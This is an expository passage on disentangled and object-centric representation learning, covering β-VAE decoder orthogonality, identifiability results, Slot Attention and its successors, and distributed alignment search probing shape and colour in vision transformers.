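To see which ones do best, we need the decoder's Jacobian, a table with one row per pixel and one column per latent unit. Each column lists how much each pixel changes when that unit rises slightly. Two columns are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero.

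Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a linear decoder that turns two units, x and y, into three outputs:

$$(x,y)\mapsto(4x+y,\;-3x+y,\;5x-y).$$

Its columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3. If the encoder adds noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ to the units, the expected squared error in the output is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂². The KL penalty limits the total precision, which we can represent by requiring σ₁σ₂ = 1. The encoder should therefore encode x more precisely than y, because errors in x add more to the output error. The table shows what happens when we rotate the code and adjust the decoder to match.

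| Rotation of the code | Expected squared error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50σ₁² + 3σ₂² | 24.5 |
| About 5 degrees | 50.3σ₁² + 2.7σ₂² | 23.2 |
| 45 degrees | 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂² | 52.4 |

At 45 degrees both units matter about equally, so noise in either one greatly increases the error. The error is lowest, at 23.2, when the two columns are exactly perpendicular.

For a given amount of precision, the lowest error is proportional to the product of the two column lengths. Multiplying this product by the sine of the angle between the columns gives the area of the parallelogram they span. Rotating the code doesn't change that area, so the product, and therefore the error, is smallest when the angle is 90 degrees.

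Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear decoders, in which the columns are perpendicular at every training image. The proof assumes that each unit is either precise or pure noise, a condition that networks met for over 90 per cent of training. It also optimises the rotations and noise levels directly instead of the network's weights, and uses a slightly altered error term. The result therefore shows which way the training objective pushes a network, but doesn't guarantee that the network gets there.

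They tested the explanation by giving a β-VAE a full covariance matrix, which allows tilted ovals. The results on dSprites, with a modified MIG as the disentanglement score, were:

| Network | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Plain VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Without the restriction, the β-VAE's decoder was almost as far from orthogonal as a random decoder, whose distance was 1.86, and its disentanglement score fell to about that of an ordinary autoencoder.

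Kumar and Poole derived a formula for the link. For Gaussian pixel noise with variance 1, the best covariance matrix Σ for an image is approximately

$$\Sigma^{-1}= I+\frac{1}{\beta}J^{\top}J,$$

where J is the decoder's Jacobian and I is the identity matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ is the sum of products for two columns, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. If Σ must be diagonal, training pushes JᵀJ to be diagonal as well. Kumar and Poole also tried matrices that allowed correlations within blocks of two or three units, and JᵀJ often took on the same block pattern. The choice of covariance could therefore encourage a network to separate groups of units instead of single ones.

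This explanation is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns how probable the images are under two models. Rotation doesn't change that probability. But a VAE maximises a lower bound on it, and the bound gets worse when the ideal ovals are tilted, so the diagonal posterior is one of the built-in preferences that the theorem requires.

### When perpendicular columns are not enough

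Orthogonality doesn't always single out the right factors. In an image of a white bar on a black background, moving the bar right darkens the pixels at its left edge and brightens those at its right edge, which we can write as (−1, 1). Widening the bar brightens both, (1, 1), so the two columns are perpendicular. But a unit that moves only the left edge and another that moves only the right edge also have perpendicular columns, because they affect different pixels.

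The diagonal posterior doesn't distinguish between these codes if position and width have equally strong effects. If position varies more across the dataset, so that its column is (−2, 2), a 45-degree rotation no longer gives perpendicular columns. Kumar and Poole state that, in general, with a Gaussian prior, the freedom to rotate disappears completely only when the units all have different posterior variances.

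*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) adds the condition that the strength of each unit's effect must depend only on that unit. Suppose the data are positions of a ball on a field. We can describe them by distances along two sides, x and y, or by the distance r from one corner and an angle θ. Both descriptions have perpendicular columns, since changing r moves the ball outwards and changing θ moves it sideways. But the same change in θ moves the ball further when r is large, so the added condition rules out r and θ. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for each unit to control one statistically independent part of the data's distribution.

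Allen also replaces the approximate formula with an exact one, which helps explain why results vary so much between runs. A diagonal posterior constrains the decoder's derivatives only on average, and only where the encoder's ovals lie in the code space. Raising β widens the ovals, so the constraint covers more of the space. In Allen's tests on dSprites, MIG broadly increased with β when the posterior was diagonal but showed no clear trend when it was full.

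Kumar and Poole suggest that runs also vary because training often stops short of the best possible solution, the only one for which their uniqueness result holds. They generated two-dimensional data from known factors and trained small VAEs for different lengths of time. With diagonal posteriors, the learned axes settled at a single orientation as the objective improved, but their orientation still varied among the less well-trained networks.

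### Independence or orthogonality?

Simon and colleagues compared the two explanations by replacing the β-VAE's diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, an invertible network that can turn a bell curve into a much more complicated shape. The objective still pushed the units towards independence, but the encoder no longer needed perpendicular columns. If independence caused disentanglement, the scores should have stayed the same or improved, since a flexible encoder can match the independent prior more closely.

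They fell on every metric. These are averages over ten random starts on dSprites and on 3DShapes, a set of coloured three-dimensional scenes:

| Metric | dSprites, diagonal | dSprites, flexible | 3DShapes, diagonal | 3DShapes, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SAP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| β-VAE metric | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
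| FactorVAE metric | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On dSprites, the FactorVAE metric fell by 0.05, while its standard deviation was about 0.10. A flexible encoder may also train differently in ways unrelated to orthogonality. But Rolínek and colleagues made a much smaller change to the encoder in their full-covariance test and got the same result.

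Simon and colleagues also ran the opposite test, adding orthogonality to a model that lacked it. A normalising flow can serve as a complete model of the data, and its training then includes the same pressure towards independent units as a VAE's. Yet ordinary flows don't disentangle. The researchers added a penalty,

$$\sum_i \log\lVert c_i\rVert-\log\lvert\det J\rvert,$$

where the c_i are the columns of the Jacobian J. It compares the product of the column lengths with the volume that the columns span, and is zero only when they are all perpendicular.

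With six independent factors, the penalty raised DCI disentanglement from 0.15 to 0.89 and MIG from 0.08 to 0.61. A VAE scored 0.48 and 0.20 on the same data. The flows with and without the penalty fitted the data about equally well, so the improvement didn't come from a better fit. But the researchers had generated the data so that the factors had perpendicular effects, which is the property the penalty encourages.

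Together, these experiments are strong evidence that orthogonality aligns the β-VAE's units with the factors. Independence still seems to help. The β-TCVAE, which has a diagonal posterior and penalises total correlation more heavily, scored 0.30 on DCI for dSprites, against 0.19 for the β-VAE. Neither pressure makes the results reliable. On 3DShapes, the β-VAE's DCI score averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

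### A positive theorem

Simon and colleagues also proved that the factors are identifiable from unlabelled data under two conditions. Factors are identifiable if any two models that produce the same data must agree on them, apart from their order and scale.

The first is that the factors change the data in perpendicular directions and meet a more technical condition on how those directions vary. The effect of changing several factors together must also be predictable from the effects of changing each one alone. According to Allen, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) proved that perpendicular directions alone are not enough to identify the factors, even when the factors are independent. The paper did find that they can be identified for conformal maps, a narrower class that preserves all angles locally.

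The theorem also requires the factors to vary across the dataset in one of two ways. They can be independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, as in linear ICA. Or each factor can have a limited range, as long as every combination of values is possible. The ball's x and y meet this second condition on a rectangular field, because every x can occur with every y. Its distance r from a corner and its angle θ don't, because the largest r occurs at only one angle, towards the opposite corner.

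Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues considered arbitrary ways of producing images and said that success would require assumptions about the data. Simon and colleagues supply such assumptions. They treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor rather than as a property to check in each dataset.

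Some ordinary factors don't fit that definition. A stronger lamp and lighter skin both brighten the pixels of a face, so their columns are not perpendicular. A network limited to factors with perpendicular effects would have to describe such faces with a different pair, even though people regard lighting and skin colour as separate.

### Correlated factors

When factors are correlated, rewarding independence can favour an entangled code, as it did with the coloured squares and circles. Suppose larger circles tend to appear further right, so that h and s have a correlation of 0.8. The mixed factors u and v are then independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The total correlation is zero for u and v but about 0.51 nats for h and s. A method that penalised total correlation with a weight of 4 would add about 2 nats to the loss for the correct code and nothing for the mixed one.

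Dropping the independence requirement isn't enough, because a model that allows any joint distribution of its factors can explain any data, even by treating each measurement as a factor. Simon and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that every combination of factor values can occur, however rarely. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. If one factor determines another, some combinations are impossible and the theorem doesn't apply. The Hausdorff method of Roth and colleagues also looks for codes whose values can occur in every combination.

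To test this, Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on three, six or nine factors, half of them with dependent factors. With the orthogonality penalty, the flows recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones. They measured recovery in two ways. Joshi and colleagues found that the first measure, MCC, can be misleadingly high for correlated factors, but the second compares the Jacobians directly and doesn't have this problem.

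The conditions were favourable, however, because the dependent data typically included a 25 per cent share of uniformly distributed examples, which ensured that even unusual combinations appeared. Real datasets may have no examples of some combinations. Results were also worse with nine factors. Some networks learned codes that folded back on themselves, so the researchers added another penalty that used some knowledge of the factors' ranges. Computing the whole Jacobian at every training step also takes too much computation for images, and enforcing orthogonality with less computation remains an open problem.

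### What extra information can settle

Locatello and colleagues recommended looking beyond still, unlabelled images to data with more information about the factors. Sometimes a little extra information is enough, as in the example of the two circle-drawing programs, where the task is to discover that the true factors are h and s rather than u and v.

If a code differs from the true one only by a rotation, a single labelled image can be enough to determine the angle. For example, a circle of average size at position 2 has the code (2, 0) in the true coordinates and (1.41, −1.41) in the rotated ones, so the rotation is 45 degrees. More complicated mixtures need more labels. Labels can also help people choose the best of several trained networks. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do this without labels.

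If two pictures of circles differ only in size, and the size rises by 1, only one number changes in the true code, but u and v both rise by 0.71. A method that prefers codes in which few numbers change will therefore choose h and s. The pairs don't need labels showing which factor changed, but they do need enough variety. If position and size always changed together, the method would prefer a code with one unit for the combined change.

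In a video, factors often change at different speeds. Suppose position changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while size changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The current position doesn't help predict the next size. For the mixed factors u and v, however, the current u has a correlation of −0.4 with the next v, which reveals the mixing. If position and size changed at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and the rotation would stay hidden. Locatello and colleagues considered video especially promising because Hyvärinen and Morioka had used changes over time to prove identifiability for nonlinear ICA in 2016. Recording an agent's moves between frames, as in the symmetry-based experiments, adds more information.

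**Auxiliary variables.** Nonlinear ICA can also use a second variable recorded with each image, such as which camera took it. Suppose position has a standard deviation of 1 in pictures from one camera and 3 in pictures from another, while size has the same distribution in both. In the second camera's pictures, u and v have a correlation of −0.8, but h and s are still independent. Only the true factors are independent for both cameras. Khemakhem and colleagues extended this approach to VAEs in 2020 and proved uniqueness results for models whose factors are independent once the auxiliary variable is known.

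The same kinds of information can help when the factors are correlated. If large circles usually appear on the right, requiring independence favours the mixed code, but a pair of pictures in which the circle grows without moving still shows that size can change by itself.

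## What more is needed when a scene contains several objects?

Each picture in dSprites, the dataset on which the β-VAE did well, shows a single shape. When a picture shows two, a code can separate colour from shape perfectly and still not record which colour belongs to which shape. For example, a network that only lists the features it finds would give "red, blue, square, circle" both for a red square beside a blue circle and for a blue square beside a red circle.

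The plain code from the first section has the same problem if a network adds up the codes of the objects in a picture. The product code, whose second number is colour times shape, does not:

| Scene | Sum of plain codes | Sum of product codes |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0) | (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2) |
| Blue square and red circle | (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0) | (−1, −1) + (1, −1) = (0, −2) |

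The entangled code differs between the two scenes because one of its numbers depends on the combination of colour and shape. A network could therefore keep such scenes distinct by giving every combination its own unit, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. CLEVR-Hard, a set of computer-drawn scenes, has 137 colours, 3 shapes and 2 materials, which makes 822 combinations from 142 separate values. A network that had never been trained on a purple metal cube would also have no trained unit for one, however many purple, metal or cubic things were in its training data.

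Keeping track of which features belong to the same object is called object binding, and the difficulty of doing it is the binding problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) divides the problem into three parts: splitting the scene into objects, representing each object, and reasoning with the results. *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) adopts this division. People find binding hard too. They get worse at searching for a particular combination of features as the scene contains more objects and the objects share more features.

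### Two separate demands

The phrase "disentangled object representation" combines two requirements. The code has to keep the objects apart, and it has to keep each object's properties apart. A code can meet either one without the other, as three codes for the red square and blue circle show:

| Code | Objects apart? | Properties apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain codes added together: (0, 0) | No | Yes |
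| One product code per object: (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | Yes | No |
| One plain code per object: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | Yes | Yes |

A β-VAE is designed to meet the second requirement but has no mechanism for the first. A single unit for horizontal position can't represent the positions of two shapes. A second set of units could represent the second object, but nothing in the picture determines which object is number 1 and which is number 2, and seven objects can be listed in 5,040 orders.

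Suppose the code lists objects from left to right. A red square at position 1 and a blue circle at position 2 give (1, red, 2, blue). If the square moves to position 3, the code becomes (2, blue, 3, red). Only one object moved, but both colour entries changed.

Other rules have similar problems. If a rod with identical circles at its two ends makes half a turn about its middle, the picture looks the same as it did at the start, but the circles have changed places. A code that followed each circle smoothly would end with its two sets swapped. Since the same picture must give the same code, the encoder's output has to jump somewhere during the turn, and neural networks are poor at producing jumps. A list of fixed length also has no room for an extra object.

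### How Slot Attention works

Researchers responded by designing networks to separate objects. Two early models kept the VAE but gave each object its own code. *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) trains a VAE together with an attention network that uses masks to select one region of the image at a time, so that the same VAE can encode each region. IODINE, introduced in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Kaufman and colleagues, 2019), starts with an estimate of how to divide the whole image and refines it repeatedly.

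Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, replaced this machinery with a simpler module. (Francesco Locatello is also first author of the impossibility theorem.) The module fills a set of slots, which are vectors that each have room for one object. All slots use the same format, and any slot can hold any object. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into feature vectors x₁, …, x_N, one for each small patch, and adds information about where the patch is.
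2. The slots s₁, …, s_K start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and width the network learns.
3. Every patch gets a score with every slot, which is higher the better they match:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt D}.$$

4. A softmax over the slots turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

5. Each slot collects the average of the patch features, weighted by its shares:

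$$u_j=\frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}.$$

6. A small recurrent network combines the slot's old value with u_j to give its new value.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

Here k, q and v are learned linear maps, and D is the number of dimensions they map to.

The slots compete in step 4 because the softmax runs over the slots. Each patch's attention weights sum to 1 across the slots, so one slot can get more weight on a patch only if others get less. In ordinary attention, the softmax runs over the patches, so two slots could both concentrate on the red square and ignore the circle.

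A simplified version without the learned parts shows the effect. Half the patches are red, with the value +1, and half are blue, with the value −1. Two slots start at 0.2 and −0.1. Each score is 4 times the patch value times the slot value, and each slot takes its weighted average as its new value after every round.

| Rounds completed | Slot A | Slot B | Share of each red patch that slot A gets next |
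|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 99.96% |

A small random difference in the slots' starting values has become a clean division between red and blue. If both slots had started at the same value, they would have had equal attention weights for every patch and stayed identical.

To train the module without labels, Locatello and colleagues used a decoder to turn each slot separately into an image and a mask. The masks determine how much each slot contributes to each pixel, and training reduces the difference between the combined image and the original. Reordering the starting slots reorders the final slots in the same way. This is equivariance to the order of the slots, whereas the 2018 definition concerns equivariance to changes in the world.

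The table shows how well the slots matched the true objects, measured by the adjusted Rand index. A score of 100 means the pixels were grouped perfectly, and 0 means the grouping was no better than chance. The scores exclude the background, and Slot Attention's score on Tetrominoes also excludes one failed run.

| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
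| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Ordered list (Slot MLP) | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The last row shows a control in which an ordinary network fills a fixed, ordered list of slots. Its low scores support the argument that ordered lists are poorly suited to interchangeable objects.

Slot Attention can run with more slots than it had in training because every slot starts from the same distribution, but someone still has to choose the number. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues found that choosing the wrong number, especially during training, made slot-based networks split single objects or merge separate ones (*Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, 2023).

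### What slots leave mixed

Slot Attention's training does not reward separating colour from shape within a slot, because the decoder can undo any mixing, as in an ordinary autoencoder. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) therefore call an ordinary slot "an entangled vector" in *Neural Systematic Binder*.

A slot's directions are more orderly than its single units. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, made pairs of pictures in which one object changed in one property, for example from red to blue, and subtracted the object's slot before the change from its slot after it. They then compared these differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. With Slot Attention on CLEVR-Easy, a simple dataset of rendered objects, the similarity was 0.66 when two objects underwent the same change and 0.22 for changes to different properties.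 Adding the red-to-blue difference to another red object's slot turned that object blue in the decoded picture.

Slots therefore have approximate directions for properties, although nobody designed them to. The approximation is loose, since a similarity of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees. A different slot model had similarities of only 0.22 and 0.10 on MOVi-C, which has scanned objects on natural backgrounds.

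### Separating properties within a slot

One way to meet both requirements is to put a β-VAE inside an object-based model. *Representation Matters* (2020) did this by setting β to 5 in MONet. Singh and colleagues instead built the Neural Systematic Binder, or SysBinder, which divides each slot into blocks, such as 8 blocks of 256 numbers. They intended each block to hold one property.

The slots first compete for patches, as in Slot Attention. SysBinder then cuts the information that each slot has collected into segments, one per block, and a separate small network updates each block from its own segment. Finally, each block has to pass through a bottleneck:

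$$b_m \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{b_m C_m^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) C_m.$$

Here b_m is the block, d is its length and C_m is the block's table of 64 learned vectors, called prototypes. The formula replaces the block with a weighted mixture of its prototypes. All objects share these tables, so a block works best if it stores something that recurs across objects, such as a colour. Training does not specify which block should hold which property.

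Singh and colleagues compared SysBinder with IODINE, Slot Attention and SLATE, a slot model with a transformer decoder. SysBinder nearly doubled the DCI scores for disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard. It also worked on CLEVR-Tex, where objects and backgrounds have realistic textures and most of the other models failed. In a more direct test, the researchers swapped one block between two objects and decoded the result. The objects exchanged colour, for example, while their other properties stayed the same.

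When Singh and colleagues removed the prototypes, SysBinder found the objects just as well, and its slots still contained information about the objects' properties, but the disentanglement and completeness scores fell sharply. This is good evidence that separating objects and separating properties require different mechanisms.

The size of SysBinder's lead is harder to interpret. The scores treated each block as one unit for SysBinder but each single number as a unit for the other models. In those models, a slot that encoded colour along one direction spanning many numbers would have scored badly. The swapping test doesn't have this problem, but Singh and colleagues describe the absolute performance as far from perfect.

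Later methods divide slots differently. *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, Collu and colleagues, 2024) assigns shape and texture to separate numbers in each slot before training, which makes it possible to transfer a texture from one object to another. LinSlot learns ordinary slots first, then looks for blocks whose contributions add up to each slot. It scored higher than SysBinder on disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, roughly matched the best method on CLEVR-Tex, and varied less between runs. Even SysBinder's best run had trouble swapping size on CLEVR-Hard. Gandhi and colleagues also proved that the blocks are identifiable under certain assumptions, but the proof takes the slots as given. The tests of SysBinder and LinSlot's blocks all used rendered scenes with two or three objects.

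### From rendered scenes to photographs

In photographs, an object can contain many colours and textures, so similarity between pixels is a poor guide to whether they belong to the same object. The slot models that work on real scenes mostly start from a large pretrained vision model. In DINOSAUR, for example, the slots reconstruct features rather than pixels. The features come from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) developed a fine-tuned version, FT-DINOSAUR, in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*.

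Papers disagree on whether slots can learn from photographs without this help. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) trained a slot model from scratch on at most 241,000 photographs. The model performed about as well as slot models built on DINOv2, a later version of DINO that had learned from 142 million images. But *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) states that no model has yet learned both to divide natural images into objects and to represent those objects, and that models trained from scratch produce regions that do not line up with objects.

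### Are built-in slots still needed?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that segmentation models have largely solved the problem that slots were meant to solve. A segmentation model outlines the objects in an image. Each object can then be cut out and encoded by itself, however many there are. They compared two such models, HQES and SAM, with FT-DINOSAUR on MOVi-C and the more crowded MOVi-E. The scores measure how closely the best mask overlaps each object:

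| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models learned from images with outlined objects, while slot models learn without outlines. This difference matters to anyone studying how objects could be discovered without supervision, but much less to someone who just needs the objects separated.

Cutting out objects also improved classification when backgrounds were misleading. On Waterbirds, where the background can suggest the wrong type of bird, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 83.6 per cent without masks to 92.1 with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0 with HQES's. However, the correct label was used to decide which cut-out was the bird. When the cut-out was chosen without the label, accuracy with HQES's masks was 86.8 per cent. On another dataset, ImageNet-9, they lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 88.6.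 Masks also don't separate an object's colour from its shape. That depends on the network that encodes the cut-out, and whether pretrained vision transformers separate the two is another question.

The main reply in favour of slots is that they make objects easier to use. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained transformers to answer questions about rendered scenes, using either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or 7 slots built from them. The test scenes contained only combinations of properties that were absent from training. These are the percentages of correct answers on CLEVRTex when training covered 80, 40 or 20 per cent of all combinations:

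| Input and size of the answering network | 80% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, 2 layers | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots, 2 layers | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Patches, 5 layers | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots, 5 layers | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

The slots helped most when the answering network was small. Squeezing the patches into seven vectors with ordinary attention did not give the same benefit, so the shorter input alone can't explain the improvement. But CLEVRTex was the most favourable of the three datasets. On the other two, slots gained at most 1.6 points with the small network and often did slightly worse with the large one. The slot models had also received extra training on images from each dataset, while DINOv2 had not.

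Dev and colleagues connected four slot models to pretrained language models and trained each combination to answer questions about photographs. Patches scored higher than slots in almost every comparison. With the language model Vicuna-7B, DINOv2's patches scored 63.1 on GQA, a question-answering test, and the best slot model scored 56.8. The gap was wider on RefCOCO, which tests locating the object a phrase describes, at 67.4 against 45.1. Raising the number of slots from 7 to 144 made little difference.

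Dev and colleagues traced part of the loss to the way slots store information. They kept FT-DINOSAUR's masks but replaced each slot with the average of DINOv2's patch features inside its mask. A linear classifier then named the object correctly 61 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent with the original slots. With these averages as input, better masks also led to better answers. Dividing a scene into objects is therefore useful, but the slots discard details that the patches contain. A probe trained on the patches could also usually identify which of them belonged to the same object more accurately than the slots grouped them.

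The two studies are compatible. Kapl and colleagues also found that patches match or outperform slots when given enough varied data and a larger answering network, and Dev and colleagues started from language models that had already learned a great deal. Slots look most useful when data or computing power is scarce.

Patches do not solve the binding problem either. Dev and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except the objects mentioned in the question. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, the score of the vision-language model Qwen-2.5-VL rose from 78.7 to 81.9. Some of that gain may come from the detector that located the objects, because if it finds nothing, the whole image goes black and the answer is obvious. They then encoded both versions of the photograph separately and replaced some of the original's patch vectors with those from the blacked-out version.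 Replacing only the background vectors gave 81.5, while replacing only the object's vectors gave 79.1. Most of the interference therefore seems to arise in the language model, after the vision model has encoded the image. They suggest keeping the detailed patches and adding a mechanism that selects the ones relevant to the question.

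## Do trained vision transformers store an object's shape and colour separately?

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* that some vision transformers keep an object's shape and colour in separate subspaces, although their design does not reserve a place for each property. An experimenter can therefore change one property inside the running network and leave the other alone. The result holds for the early layers of two pretrained models, after further training on a task about simple coloured shapes. The paper cites Higgins and colleagues' 2018 definition of "disentangled" but does not involve the β-VAE.

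### Two tasks about sameness

The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, which makes 256 combinations. In the first task, discrimination, each picture shows two objects on a white background. The right answer is "same" if they match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise.

The second task, relational match-to-sample, uses four objects in two pairs. The network has to judge whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the two judgements. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does. Many animals can do the first task, but animals and children under six struggle with the second.

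Each task had 6,400 training images, half of them labelled "same". Lepori and colleagues added random noise to the colours so that no two objects of the same colour had identical pixels, which stopped the networks from comparing single pixels. They also aligned the objects with the patches that a vision transformer divides its input into. Each object fitted inside a single patch in models with large patches, and inside a two-by-two block of patches in the others.

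They fine-tuned five pretrained models, meaning that they trained them further on one of the tasks, and also trained one model from scratch. CLIP had learned to match images with captions, and the ImageNet model had learned to classify labelled photographs. DINO and DINOv2 had learned without labels, as had MAE, which fills in hidden parts of images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test images:

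| Model | Pretraining images | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Photorealistic discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| From scratch | none | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

The last column shows how the models trained on flat shapes performed, without further training, on 1,024 computer-rendered scenes of objects on a table. The scenes varied in texture, rotation and camera angle. Only CLIP did better than chance.

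### From within objects to between them

Attention heads carry information between patches, and each of these models has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, with 12 heads per layer. Lepori and colleagues ran 1,000 images through each model and measured how much of each head's attention from an object's patches went to patches outside that object. A head scores close to 0 if nearly all of this attention stays within the object and close to 1 if nearly all of it goes elsewhere.

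In CLIP, most heads in the first six layers attended within objects, and this attention peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in discrimination and layer 5 in match-to-sample. In match-to-sample, attention between the two pairs peaked later still. A person might work through the task in the same order. After layer 6, nearly all the attention from object patches went to the blank background, and the model may be using those background patches as scratch space.

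Lepori and colleagues call the two phases the perceptual and relational stages. DINOv2 showed the same sequence a little less clearly, and the ImageNet model showed it loosely. DINO and MAE mixed the two kinds of attention throughout, and the discrimination model trained from scratch had almost no heads that attended within objects.

These patterns show where information could flow, but not what the information is. A layer that attends only within objects could still store shape and colour mixed together.

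### How distributed alignment search works

To find out how the models store the two properties, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It looks for a subspace that can be swapped between two runs of a network so that one chosen property, and nothing else, goes with it. For colour at one layer, the search goes like this:

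1. Freeze the network's weights, so that the search cannot change the network itself.
2. Run the network on a base image and a source image, and record the vectors for one object in each.
3. Rotate both vectors with the same matrix R.
4. Replace some of the numbers in the rotated base vector with the corresponding numbers from the source. A mask of ones and zeros, m, determines which.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the run finish.
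6. Compare the network's answer with the answer that would be right if only the colour had changed, and adjust R and m to make that answer more likely.
7. After many such pairs, test the final R and m on new ones.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$\hat h = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number.

The rotated code from the first section shows why the rotation matters. In that code, a red square is (0, 1.41) and a blue circle is (0, −1.41). Suppose we want to give the square the circle's colour. Replacing the square's first number with the circle's changes nothing, and replacing the second gives (0, −1.41), a blue circle, so the shape changes too. But if R turns the plane back by 45 degrees, the two vectors become (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing the first number then gives (−1, 1), and rotating this forward again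 gives (−1.41, 0), the code for a blue square.

No rotation can do this for the product code, whose second number is colour times shape. In that code, the red square is (1, 1), the blue circle is (−1, 1) and the blue square is (−1, −1). Swapping part of the red square's vector for the same part of the blue circle's moves it by at most the distance between them, which is 2. The blue square is 2.83 away from the red square, so no such swap can produce it.

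In the original DAS, researchers had to choose how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number. Lepori and colleagues used a closely related method, in which the mask starts with values between 0 and 1 that become ones and zeros during training. A small penalty on the number of ones keeps the subspace from growing larger than necessary.

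### One swap, step by step

For example, a base image shows a red star and a blue star, and the network correctly answers "different". A source image shows a blue cross and a green cross, for which "different" is also the right answer. We run the network on both images, replace the colour part of the red star's representation with that of the blue cross, and let the base run finish. If colour has its own subspace, the network is now comparing two blue stars and should answer "same".

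Copying the source image's answer would not work, because that answer is also "different". Copying the blue cross's whole vector would fail too, because the network would then be comparing a cross with a star. This second safeguard depends on the source object having a different shape. If it were another blue star, copying its whole vector would give the right answer even if the network did not store shape and colour separately.

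The search also used swaps in the opposite direction, which make two matching objects different by giving one of them a new colour. These are weaker evidence, because a swap that scrambled the star's shape along with its colour would also turn "same" into "different". Such a swap would fail to turn "different" into "same", which requires the shape to stay intact, so it would score 50 per cent on equal numbers of both kinds.

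### What the swaps showed

In CLIP and DINOv2, colour swaps and shape swaps both worked in the early layers on both tasks, but did no better than chance from about layer 5 onwards. The object's patches may still encode colour at that depth. Attention between the objects is strongest around there, so a likely explanation is that later layers no longer use the original patches, and changing them no longer affects the result.

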